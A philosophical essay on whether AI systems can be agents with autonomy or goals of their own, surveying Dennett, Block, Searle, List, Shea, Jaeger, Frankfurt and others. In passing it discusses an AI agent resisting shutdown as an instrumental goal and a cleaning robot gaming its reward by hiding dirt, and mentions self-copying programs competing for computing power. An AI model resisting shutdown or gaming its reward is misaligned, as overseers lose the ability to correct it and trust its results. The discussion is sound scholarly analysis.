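Dennett imagines improving a thermostat bit by bit, giving it eyes that can spot shivering people, some facts about winter in Winnipeg, and the ability to buy its own fuel. At the start, its inner state might as well be about the water level in a tank, because somebody could easily wire it to one. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do, and makes it more natural to say that its states are about heat and this room. But he insists that there is "no magic moment" at which it begins to represent the world, and that people differ from it only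 in degree, though enormously.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that a machine could behave just as an intelligent person would and have no intelligence at all. The paper argues against the idea behind the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell it from a person.

Block thought the test relied too much on the judges. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code, mostly by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock question. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine because it sounded like a machine. So Block removed the judge from the definition and asked about a machine that can reply sensibly to anything anyone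 might type.

Such a machine could work from a list, written by its programmers, of every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a person types an opening remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. Because the machine never works anything out, Block concluded that whatever intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

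He claims only that some kinds of internal process don't qualify as intelligent, not that a mind has to work the way ours does. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their psychology worked differently from ours.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. If the person makes twenty remarks, each chosen from only a thousand possibilities, the table needs replies for 1,000^20, or 10^60, different conversations, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett doesn't discuss Block in *True Believers*, but he argues there that small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, so a finite brain that copes with as much as ours does must have some very efficient way of representing the world.

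Block can reply that he never claimed anyone could build the machine. If intelligence is just the capacity to behave sensibly, then any machine with that capacity is intelligent, no matter how large it is, but this machine doesn't seem intelligent.

His objection succeeds against a definition, but it does much less damage to behaviour as evidence. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers is far too small to hold 10^60 stored replies, so when it converses sensibly about whatever comes up, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. (What it is doing instead remains an open question.)

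In small enough domains, though, such lookup tables exist. Programmers have worked out the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces on the board, and a program that consults those results plays such endings perfectly. An opponent can predict its play by assuming that it wants to win and knows how, yet it only looks up answers. This suggests that predictive success on one narrow task is weak evidence of agency, and that Dennett was right to require success across many situations.

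### The thirsty lawn

John Searle raised a different objection to Dennett, distinguishing things that have beliefs and desires from things that people merely describe that way. A person who has had nothing to drink all day is thirsty. People also say a lawn is thirsty, but the lawn doesn't want anything, and Searle calls this as-if intentionality. A written sentence about thirst really is about something, but only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived.

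Only the thirsty person has intrinsic intentionality, which doesn't depend on how anyone else describes or uses them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle regards this kind as biologically more basic and as the source of the meaning of language. He denied that running a program is enough to produce intrinsic intentionality. For him, a chess computer's "desire" to save its queen is no more intrinsic than the lawn's thirst.

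Dennett thought that separating systems that really have beliefs from those that are merely useful to describe that way would be a "Sisyphean labor", unless somebody ended it by decree. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, and used this idea to protect a water pump. Dennett considers the case dubious, but says that treating lightning as if it had wants works a little.

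Our inability to tell intrinsic intentionality from the observer-relative kind is a weak objection to Searle's distinction. Doctors once could not tell a viral infection from a bacterial one, but the difference was there all along. A stronger objection is that Searle gives no way to check which kind a system has. I may know my own thirst directly, but that doesn't help me judge a clam or a computer program. The philosopher Van Moer complains that the literature does not strictly define intrinsic intentionality, that many writers confuse it with original intentionality, and that most overlook the possibility that intentionality could be partly intrinsic and partly relative to an observer. Searle's distinction excludes thermostats and includes people, but it does little to settle disputed cases until someone can say what to look for in a brain that a program must lack.

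### Choosing what to observe

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders accepted that whether a system is an agent depends on how one observes it, and tried to make this precise using levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the set of features an observer has chosen to record. They call a system an agent at a given level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at that level. It is interactive if it and its surroundings affect each other, autonomous if it can change its state without anything outside acting on it, and adaptable if its experience can change the rules that govern those changes. At the level of what a video camera would record in half a minute, a pendulum is autonomous but not an agent, because it doesn't interact with anything.

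Whether a system counts as adaptable can depend on the level at which it is described. Consider a program that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who sees only its games sees its way of playing change with experience, so at that level the program is adaptable. Someone who can read the code sees a single fixed procedure, which includes the instructions for updating the program's own numbers, so at that level it is not adaptable.

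This doesn't make autonomy a matter of taste, because once two observers agree on what to record, they can't both be right if one says the program adapts and the other says it doesn't. But somebody has to choose what to record, just as somebody has to choose Abel and colleagues' reference frames. Floridi and Sanders choose according to the purpose of the inquiry, and theirs was to find out which systems can be sources of moral good and harm. Someone who wants to know whether a machine has begun to make its own decisions still needs a reason to prefer the level where it looks like a player to the one where it looks like a procedure.

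### List's three conditions

The reason List (2024) gives in *Can AI systems have free will?* is that we already prefer higher-level descriptions of people. A neuroscientist can describe a voter as a mass of firing cells, but political scientists explain her vote by her preferences, and we don't take the neural description to prove them wrong.

List says that a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action open to it. And it must have causal control, meaning that those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. He intends these conditions to capture the ordinary distinction courts make between a premeditated crime and harm done by a sleepwalker. They don't require a system to break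 the laws of nature, be conscious, or be hard to predict.

A computer running a deterministic algorithm seems to fail the condition about alternatives, because its present state fixes its next one. For List, whether it has alternatives depends on how finely we describe that state. Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction where both roads lead to the depot. The algorithm sends it left if its memory holds one pattern of bits, and right if it holds a slightly different one. Given the exact bits, only one turn is possible. But if we describe the robot as an agent that is at the junction, wants to reach the depot and knows that either road will do, both patterns fit the description, so both turns are compatible with it.

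At the level of the bits, "possible" thus means possible given the exact state, while at the level of the agent it means possible given what the robot believes and wants. A system can therefore be deterministic at the lower level and still have more than one possible future at the higher one. List holds that the higher level is the relevant one because free will concerns the agent's options.

List would agree with a sceptic that, at the level of the bits, a robot holding the first pattern was never going to turn right. The problem is that alternatives of this kind are very common. "A coin is spinning in the air" is compatible with both heads and tails, but the coin isn't choosing. The condition about intentional agency must be what separates the robot from the coin, and List more or less concedes this when he argues that explaining something by its beliefs and desires already presupposes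 that it has options. So the condition about alternatives rebuts an argument against machine free will, but it does little to identify which machines have free will.

Causal control is easier to test. List explains it with a committee member who raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. He would not have raised it without that intention, and he would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The precise state of his neurons is a worse explanation, because many other neural states would have led to the same vote. One can test a machine for this kind of control by changing its goal to see whether its action changes, then keeping the goal fixed and varying irrelevant details to see whether its action stays the same.

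### Evidence of agency, or what agency is

To tell whether a system meets the conditions, List uses Dennett's method and asks whether the system is best explained as an agent that chooses and controls its actions. But he adds that we can treat a good explanation of this kind as an indicator of agency without defining agency by it. A driving licence indicates that its holder can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and they don't conclude that gravity is just a useful way of talking.

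If predictability from the intentional stance is what makes something a believer, Dennett has to accept Block's machine, a giant table, as one. If predictability is only evidence of belief, the table could be predictable in this way without having beliefs, and examining how it works could change our minds. List doesn't always keep to the evidential reading. He also writes that a system which passes "counts as having free will" in a pragmatic sense, which sounds like a definition. The evidential reading is more defensible because it allows observers to be wrong.

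List also requires that the agent-level explanation be better than the alternatives. A thermostat fails this test because the mechanical explanation is just as good and simpler. He says the same of a chess computer, which one can describe as a device that maps each board position to a unique next position, without saying that it wants anything.

That is hard to reconcile with Dennett's chess player, who relied on the program's aims because the mechanical alternative was hopeless. The mapping that List mentions would need an entry for every chess position, and there are far too many to write out. The only short way to state it is to say that the computer picks the move that scores highest on its objective function, which is close to saying that it has a goal. List admits in a footnote that someone might argue this. If that argument is right, chess computers either pass his test or fail it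 for a reason he hasn't given.

List suggests that an AI system might qualify as having free will if it is so complex that explanations without agency become practically infeasible. Complexity would then matter because it can rule out competing explanations. But whether an explanation is feasible depends on who is doing the explaining, and better tools for reading a network's internal states could later make the same system easier to explain mechanically. It would be odd if the system lost its free will as a result. On the evidential reading it wouldn't, because only the evidence for its free will would have changed.

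### A language-model agent in Minecraft

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, plays the building game Minecraft by repeatedly calling the language model GPT-4. One call proposes the next task, based on what Voyager is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed. Another writes a short program to carry out the task, and a third checks whether the program worked. Voyager stores working programs for later use. The designers supplied the overall aim, to discover as many different things as possible, but not the list of tasks.

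Suppose Voyager has a wooden pickaxe and some stone. We would expect it to make a stone pickaxe, because it seeks better tools and has a record of what it is carrying. No one could get that prediction by multiplying out GPT-4's parameters, so there is a good case that Voyager has intentional agency. It could also hunt a pig, which is equally compatible with its aim and situation, so it has alternatives in List's sense.

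Causal control is less certain. If someone edited the record to show that Voyager already had the stone pickaxe, Voyager should move on to something else. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning should not change Voyager's plans. Language models sometimes fail the second kind of test, and List mentions their inconsistent answers as a reason to doubt that they have stable beliefs.

Frank Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, is firmer about Voyager, concluding that it and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone, both have functional free will. Martela builds on Dennett and List, and calls free will "functional" if we need to assume it to understand and predict what something does. He argues that the only workable explanation of either system is that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He does not claim that they are conscious, or that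 their intentions interrupt the physical chain of causes.

Anyone who has read Voyager's code can explain a good deal of its behaviour without mentioning intentions. For example, it gives up on a task after several failed attempts because its designers set a limit on the number of attempts. But reading the code isn't enough to predict that its next task will be to make a stone pickaxe. Whether we need to talk about goals therefore depends on what we want to explain, and Martela has shown that we need to for some questions. That may be enough to meet his definition, but it doesn't settle whether the goals are real states of the machine.

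Some philosophers deny that language models are agents. Anandi Hattiangadi told a symposium in Montreal in May 2026 that these models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and merely reproduce statistical patterns in text, as Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. At the same meeting, Jeff Sebo instead distinguished minimal agency, which involves adaptive, goal-directed behaviour, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which adds the ability to revise them in light of reasons. He also warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people.

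The fact that a model learned by predicting text doesn't settle the matter in Hattiangadi's favour. List cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that tracking the state of the world may be a good way to predict text, so training could produce something like beliefs as a by-product. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode where places are and when things happened. That is some evidence of internal representation, but not of desires.

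### Looking inside for unity of purpose

Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence comes from inside the model, and some philosophers think agency depends on a system's internal workings. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, contrasts these realists with instrumentalists, who count a system as representing a goal if its behaviour shows the right pattern. Realists say the system must have internal states that stand for goals and for ways of reaching them, and must compute with those states.

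The views in this dispute differ on what autonomy depends on. Timaite and Castelle hold that agency consists in being treated as an agent, which makes autonomy subjective, or at least dependent on what a community does. Searle gives it the same status in computers, but not in people. For Dennett and List, autonomy is a fact we discover by finding which description works best, and Floridi and Sanders agree once someone has fixed the level of abstraction. For Block and the realists, it depends on a system's internal workings, as it does for Searle in the case of people.

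Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* combines the approaches. Dung accepts that a Dennett-style pattern in behaviour is enough for a minimal kind of goal-directedness, which a chess engine has but a pocket calculator lacks, because there is no state it keeps seeking. But Dung thinks agency involves much more. For instance, a more demanding kind of goal-directedness requires a system to represent separately how good various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to choose by combining the two. A system that has only learned which actions tend to succeed doesn't do this, though it may behave identically for long periods.

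Shea argues that realists have overlooked the need for coherence. When an instrumentalist ascribes goals on the basis of a pattern in behaviour, the behaviour must be coherent, or there would be no pattern to find. A realist who finds a goal represented inside a system has no such guarantee, since the system might represent a dozen goals and pursue each at the expense of the rest. Shea gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and wants his friends to think well of him. He needs a fairly stable way of weighing one goal against the other, because if he holds back one moment and gorges himself the next, he achieves neither.

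A language-model agent could easily have this problem. Suppose a company asks one to cut the cost of its website and keep the site fast. On Monday the agent shuts down half the servers to save money, on Tuesday it rents them again because pages are loading slowly, and on Wednesday it shuts them down again. Each decision might follow from a clearly represented goal and a competent calculation, so a realist who examined any single day would find an agent. Over the week, though, the agent has mostly undone its own work. Shea would count it as less of an agent for that reason, and he expects the danger to grow as systems get better at pursuing many goals, because they have more ways to interfere with their own work.

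Shea does not require perfect consistency, which people also lack. He treats unity of purpose as one dimension along which a system can be more or less of an agent, so it doesn't supply a cut-off. But investigators can check how a system trades its goals off over time and whether any internal mechanism keeps those trade-offs steady. The verdict on the servers example would be the same whether the agent's goals were its own or the company's, a question Shea took up separately in 2026.

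## Does autonomy require purposes of its own?

The agent that kept shutting down servers and renting them again had two goals, and the company had given it both. Many people would say that it therefore can't be making its own decisions, however well it balances those goals. If they are right, doing harder tasks or running for longer brings a machine no closer to autonomy, and machines and people could differ in kind. But "its own" can mean several things, and biologists mean something different by it than most philosophers of action do.

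### Systems that make themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, meaning that they produce the parts that produce them. A cell's enzymes make the molecules of its membrane. The membrane holds the enzymes together and lets in the materials the cell needs to make more enzymes. If either fails, so does the other. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars and somebody else has to build the factory.

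*The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) reports that Maturana and Varela defined autonomy as a system's subordination of all changes to maintaining its own organisation. Moreno and colleagues exclude a candle flame because it only reacts to disturbances and can't select a response, even though its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it and its temperature and upward draught recover after a small puff of air. They also cite the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, who held that nothing acts unless it has some choice between alternatives, however basic. A tree that bends in the wind and springs back has no such choice. A cell, however, pumps ions across its membrane to keep its internal pressure safe. The pump obeys the laws of physics just as the tree does, so the difference must be that the cell has built a part that channels the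 effects of those laws in one direction.

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned this approach into a definition of agency. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, quotes three of their conditions: the system must be distinguishable from its environment, do something by itself there, and do it according to a goal or norm. Their full definition also requires adaptive regulation, which means that the system adjusts its dealings with its surroundings so as to stay viable. A bacterium and a robot vacuum cleaner compare like this:

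| Condition | Bacterium | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Builds and repairs its own membrane | Has a casing that a factory made |
| Source of action | Swims, using energy from its food | Drives, using energy from its battery |
| Norms | Poison is bad for it, because poison can kill it | Dust left on the floor is bad only by its owner's standards |
| Adaptive regulation | Changes how it swims when food gets scarcer | Returns to its dock when the battery is low |

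The robot's trip to the dock looks like self-preservation. But if it doesn't get there, it just stops, and someone can charge it a year later and find it as good as new. A bacterium that runs out of energy for long enough falls apart, because nothing is replacing its parts. That is the reason for saying that starvation is bad for the bacterium, while a flat battery is bad for the owner. (Each condition also depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary and what counts as a norm, so reference frames are a problem here too.)

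Popa accepts that AI systems can have minimal agency of this kind, but argues that people set the norms. Popa's example is a mental-health app that overestimates the risk of self-harm in uncertain cases. To explain why this makes sense, we need to know that its designers wanted people to seek help, as well as how the app works. Popa extends the argument to artificial life: if scientists gave synthetic organisms the ability to reproduce because that was cheaper than making each generation by hand, the goals of the research project would explain the offspring.

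Moreno and colleagues take the opposite view. They say that if people managed to create a truly autonomous system, the fact that it was artificial would be secondary. They seem to be right about this case. If the laboratory closed and the organisms escaped into a pond, the project's goals would still explain why the organisms exist, but not what is good or bad for them. Similarly, people bred sheepdogs to herd, but starvation is bad even for a sheepdog that never herds. So the biological line has to depend on what keeps the system going now, not on whether anyone designed it.

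### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger thinks requiring a system to have purposes of its own excludes every algorithm. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023), he names three differences between organisms and algorithms, the most important being that organisms manufacture themselves. An organism's first goal is to go on existing, and "nobody told it to do so". Algorithms can have purposes and can even choose between tasks, but Jaeger says their goals always come from outside. This includes language models, whose task is to complete phrases.

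That describes how a language model learned, but it may not be the best description of what the model does when it runs. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but that is a poor explanation of how a monk spends his day. Jaeger also cites an encyclopedia's definition of a software agent as a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation. This definition fits the programs people have wanted to build, but it can't rule out other kinds.

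Jaeger's second difference is embodiment. Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can, so that a program runs the same way on another computer. In a cell the two are inseparable, because genes can be decoded only by machinery that they help to build. This difference is real, but it isn't obvious why it should affect whether a system's goals are its own. If surgeons could copy a woman's memories and desires into a second body, the desires would hardly stop being hers.

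The last difference is between large and small worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a precise definition. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and misleading, and they first have to work out what the problem is. Jaeger holds that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems. That claim looks much weaker than it did in 2023. Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) reports that AI agents have recently solved some of the world's most famous open problems in mathematics and have hacked technology startups. The mathematics doesn't count against Jaeger, because conjectures are about as well defined as problems get. But an agent that breaks into a company's network has to find out what is there and decide which parts matter.

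Jaeger could answer that this is mimicry. But if any performance can count as mimicry, what a system can do is no longer evidence either way, and the argument has to rest on self-manufacture alone.

### Goals that nobody chose

The philosopher Tom Cochrane, who wrote the Information Age article, also thinks that AI agents lack goals of their own. He begins with Franz Brentano's view that all mental states are about something. Cochrane argues that perceiving and thinking are things we do, because in both we try to pick out some aspect of the world. On his view, a mental state is therefore a task performed for a goal, so whether AI agents have minds depends on whether they have their own goals. It is doubtful that a mental state must be a task just because it is about something, since someone who can't get a song out of her head has it in mind without trying to.

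Cochrane grants that AI agents come up with complex and unexpected sub-goals. He compares these to a footballer's sub-goal of running past a defender, which he says is meaningless without the larger goal of scoring. For an AI agent, humans supply the larger goal. He thinks that before crediting a program with agency, we would have to be convinced that its goals don't depend on a human.

The claim that an artificial agent's goals are set by humans works well for an agent that is doing what someone asked, but less well for one whose goal came about by accident. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot by rewarding it whenever a camera sees no dirt, and the robot learns to push the dirt under a rug. Nobody wanted the dirt hidden, but one could say that the company set this goal because it chose the reward. "Set by humans" would then mean only "caused by something humans did", which is also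 true of a child's goals.

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his article in *Mind & Language*, Shea (2026) argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that they currently act for purposes that others impose on them. He says this is true even when they start to pursue goals that are out of line with what people want.

This makes sense if a system's goal can differ from its purpose. The robot's goal is what it steers toward, a room with no visible dirt. Its purpose is still to clean the floor, just as a clock that runs backwards is still for telling the time. This is why the robot's owner would call hiding dirt under the rug a fault.

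According to Shea, purposes in nature arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour". A bacterium shows how that might work. It swims toward sugar, which keeps it alive and able to swim toward more. Its behaviour therefore helps to sustain it, whereas hiding dirt does nothing to sustain the robot.

The robot's training contains a weaker loop, however. Training kept whichever settings earned the reward, so the robot now hides dirt partly because hiding dirt worked before. Natural selection also keeps what worked before. Anyone who wants to draw a sharp line here has to explain why the bacterium's loop gives it a purpose of its own and the robot's doesn't. Probably the best answer is that the bacterium's loop runs through its own survival, but a company that keeps its popular models running and deletes the others starts to reduce that difference.

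Shea denies that a system's own purposes have to be organic. He says that AI systems could move towards having such purposes and already show "tiny hints" of doing so, but that people can instead choose to make AI systems more powerful while keeping them as tools. Jaeger, by contrast, predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

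An AI agent that resists being switched off may not have a purpose of its own, because it has to stay on to finish almost any task. Researchers call such goals instrumental, and *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) discusses self-preservation and power-seeking as examples. The paper treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design. One could test whether an agent resists only for the sake of its task by giving it nothing left to do. If so, it should stop resisting, whereas a bacterium keeps itself alive without any task to finish.

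### Bacteria in, capable machines out

Under a self-maintenance test, a bacterium is autonomous but a program that can do a week of skilled work is not. Critics take this as a sign that the test measures the wrong thing, though its defenders can reply that they never meant to measure ability. Hossaini argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that agency of the biological kind could emerge in digital systems without high intelligence, and that this is a more plausible danger than runaway superintelligence. A fairly stupid program that copied itself and competed for computing power could do a lot of damage.

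The self-maintenance test also puts thermostats below the threshold and adult humans above it, as it should. But bacteria pass the test too, and people who wonder whether a machine has begun to decide for itself mean something more than what bacteria do. Self-maintenance therefore can't be sufficient for making decisions in their sense.

It might still be necessary, because only something that can live or die has anything at stake. This is plausible for hunger, but less so for the woman who leaves a well-paid job because she thinks the work is dishonest. Her reason has nothing to do with staying alive, and acting on it may make that harder. Jaeger discusses suicide as a tragic exception and says that subverting the survival instinct takes considerable effort, but people often act against their own survival in smaller ways. Cochrane thinks living beings can generate goals because their minds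 develop out of the processes that keep their bodies alive. That may explain how the woman became able to care about honesty, but not what makes honesty her goal in particular.

Autopoiesis doesn't obviously specify how much of itself a system has to make. It can't require an organism to produce everything it needs, since human bodies can't make vitamin C. An AI agent that earned money and rented its own servers would keep itself running without making any of its parts. There are many possible cases in between, such as an agent that also ordered replacement chips or ran the factory that made them.

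Some researchers who favour the biological approach don't think it gives a simple test. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so stability is too easy a standard. They define autonomy by whether a system regenerates the constraints that make it work, such as a cell's enzymes and membranes. Agency, in their view, also requires the system to adjust how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen. They treat having an internal purpose as only one of several diagnostic dimensions, and say it isn't enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

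Other biologists, including Svensson (2026) in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, argue that neither concept belongs in the field. If bacteria only seem to have purposes, then purpose does not distinguish a bacterium from a robot. But Svensson's objection concerns which concepts evolutionary biologists should use in their explanations, and a concept they have no use for could still matter to someone deciding what can be harmed.

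### Governing one's own desires

Cochrane's example of a genuine agent is a person who is hungry at lunchtime and goes to a bakery for a sandwich. Kant would have chosen almost the opposite example, because he considers a will autonomous only when it acts on a law that it gives itself through reason. A will that takes its rule from anything else, including its own appetites, is heteronomous, or under another's law. Someone who avoids lying to keep her reputation is following a rule that depends on what she happens to want. If she wouldn't lie even when lying did her no harm, she would be following a law that she thinks holds for everybody.

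For Kant, acting on purposes that originate in oneself does not make one autonomous, since even hunger originates in one's own body. The moral law is the same for every rational being, and no one can invent a private one. A machine that invented its own goals and pursued them relentlessly would be no closer to autonomy in his sense than one that followed orders.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account requires less than Kant's. Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their desires, and that a desire is fully a person's own when they want it to be the one that moves them to act. He described a drug addict who wants to take the drug but also wants that desire not to move him. When this addict gives in, he acts on a desire he has rejected. Another addict is glad of his addiction and would renew it if it faded. Philosophers have since used Frankfurt's idea as an account of autonomy. A bacterium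 would be at most what Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature with no preferences about which of its desires move it.

Frankfurt thought it didn't matter how a person came to have these desires. On his account, a machine's goals could be its own even if somebody programmed them, but the machine would need to have desires and endorse some of them. An engineer could give an agent a routine that compares its current aims with a list of principles and drops any that conflict. That has roughly the right structure, but it seems to raise the same question about the list, namely whether the principles are the agent's own. The philosopher Gary Watson made a similar objection about people in 1975. He argued that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and asked why it should count as more the person's own.

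Frankfurt's account also has a problem when applied to people, because it ignores where their desires come from. A woman brought up to believe that she ought to serve men may sincerely endorse her desire to do so. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, say such cases have led some philosophers to add conditions, such as that a person's values must not result from oppression or manipulation. They think current AI systems resemble people with a severely oppressive upbringing, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise.

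The important part of that comparison is the inability to revise one's values. Every child gets her first values from other people, through something much like training and feedback, and we don't usually call that oppression. If the difference is that she can later question those values and an AI system can't, that is a limitation of present systems that future ones might not share.

Formosa and colleagues also require an adequate range of options. They borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. An AI agent with a web browser and a bank account has far more options than he does. Formosa and colleagues would say that the options must be meaningful and that the agent must choose among them by values it endorses. This condition therefore can't exclude machines without the claim about values.

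### "The Autonomy Threshold"

In a recent preprint, *The Autonomy Threshold*, Hood (2025) tries to turn these ideas into a precise criterion. He says that a system is autonomous if and only if it generated its own "terminal evaluation function", meaning its final standard of success, and no outside party keeps the authority to override that standard. Hood concludes that language models, self-driving cars and every other deployed system fail this test because they rely on loss functions, reward signals or human oversight. He calls them heteronomous instruments.

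(Even "heteronomous" may be too generous. Franz, in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*, asks whether Kant's philosophy would support either word for present-day AI. Kant used both to describe a will, and something with no will can't be under another's law any more than a stone can be disobedient.)

Hood's claim works as a definition, though he calls it a theorem, so how much it proves depends on whether the definition is a good one. His key premise is that operational independence comes in degrees while independence of evaluation is all or nothing. He infers from this that "levels of autonomy", such as the car industry's scale for automated driving, are incoherent.

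The premise is true only if "independence" means complete independence, because a system can also be partly independent. It might judge its success by ten criteria, of which it developed three. Its owner might have the authority to change some of its criteria but not others, or to change them only in an emergency. The driving scale has always measured how much of the driving a car does without help, which Hood agrees is a matter of degree. His real objection is to the word "autonomy", and it is a reasonable one.

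The legal paper *Mind The Gap* (2026) also criticizes the idea of levels, but for a different reason. It argues that laws wrongly put a chatbot and an agent that operates other software on one spectrum, because engineers build the two differently. For Hood, both are on the same side of the line. Hood and *Mind The Gap* agree that levels hide a difference in kind, but they disagree about where that difference is.

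The requirement that no one can override the system also raises a problem when applied to people. A government might acquire the authority to change a citizen's values with a drug but never use it on her, so that she lives exactly as she would have otherwise. Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a controller who could intervene but never needs to doesn't take away a person's responsibility for what she does, and many would say the same about her autonomy. Others, who think that a slave with a kind master is still not free, would agree with Hood. Either way, Hood's condition concerns the citizen's legal position at least as much as anything about the citizen herself.

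A sealed machine might draw its standard of success by lottery, with no one ever able to change the result. It seems to meet both conditions, but drawing a standard by lottery is not much like governing oneself. Hood could answer that whoever built the machine chose the lottery, so the standard still came from outside. That answer is hard to limit to machines, because people don't choose the process that forms their first values either.

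### Where human goals come from

If a goal is someone's own only when it has no outside source, nobody has goals of their own. People get hunger and fear from evolution, and many of their other motives from parents and schools. A person can revise what she was taught, but she does so by standards that also came from somewhere. To have chosen those standards herself, she would have needed earlier ones, and so on back to birth. A threshold for autonomy that required goals with no outside source would therefore exclude adult humans.

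Hood considers a version of this objection, that human standards also depend on evolution. He could reasonably reply that evolution had no purposes to impose, whereas a company that trains a model wants something from it. But this reply doesn't cover parents, who may want a great deal from their children. It also doesn't fit the robot and the rug, since nobody wanted the robot to have that goal either.

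A better reply is that autonomy depends on being able to question the goals one started with. The woman who resigned may have learned from her parents that a good salary comes first, and later changed her mind. This view fits ordinary judgements about people well, and it leaves open whether a machine could question its goals too.

According to *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020), many writers on advanced AI have thought that a machine couldn't change its final goal, at least not rationally. Suppose its final goal is to make as many paintings as possible. It will evaluate a switch to sculpture by how many paintings would result, and since there would be fewer, it will keep its goal. Totschnig argues that this reasoning rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are, and that a general AI might well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

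A machine might have to revise the goal it was given. Suppose that medieval doctors had built a machine to keep their patients' four humours in balance. As it learned about the body, it would discover that the humours don't exist. It couldn't carry on as before, and it couldn't work out what to do instead from its original goal. Someone could say that its real goal was always health and that it had only found a better means. But the same can be said of any person who has a change of heart, including the woman who resigned, who perhaps wanted self-respect all along. If goals become one's own by being revised, machines and people differ in how much they can revise their goals, and we need evidence about particular machines to say by how much.

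### When nobody holds a mandate

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, avoids the regress by ignoring where goals came from. Ferreira works at Wyrde AI and writes mainly about always-on personal assistants. He calls an agent delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation that specifies what it may do on their behalf and that they can revoke. He counts any other agent as autonomous, even if all its goals originally came from outside.

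A system must first qualify as an agent. Ferreira requires five elements, each present at least in part: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and some way of weighing what matters in the situation. A thermostat has a sensor and a set temperature, but it doesn't weigh anything, so it presumably doesn't qualify.

Ferreira separates a mandate from ownership. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, whether or not anyone holds a mandate. For example, a software company might own and operate an agent that acts for a customer. If the customer revokes the mandate, the agent loses its authority to act for them but may keep running. The company can shut it down regardless of what the customer wants. An autonomous agent still has an owner, who is responsible for it. Hood's test depends on who can override the standard of success, and someone might have that power as an owner, a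 customer, or both.

One can often check for a mandate by reading a contract, which is far easier than finding out whether a machine endorses its desires. Two lawyers with the same documents would usually agree. But the results are odd if the question is which machines decide for themselves. Ferreira classes a program that learns a game by playing against itself as autonomous, and a coding agent that completes a task for a developer as delegated, although the coding agent may face a much wider range of decisions. An accountant acting for a client would also count as a delegated agent, even though she is as self-governing as anyone.

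Ferreira's categories describe relationships, so an agent can move from one to the other without changing. Suppose a customer revokes an agent's mandate, and the company that owns the agent leaves it running with the same goals. The agent now counts as autonomous. It is useful to know that the company is now responsible for what the agent does, but the agent will make the same choices it would have made under the mandate.

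## What mathematics says about finding an agent in a system

A contract can show who has authority over an agent, but watching what the agent does seems a more sensible way to learn its goals. AI researchers do this with inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which awards points for situations or actions, and the machine learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as many points as possible. In the inverse problem, the researcher starts with the policy and tries to work out the reward function.

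In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a reward function from behaviour. One of their main difficulties was that too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if a reward function gives zero for everything, every policy scores zero, so all policies are optimal. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with that reward function.

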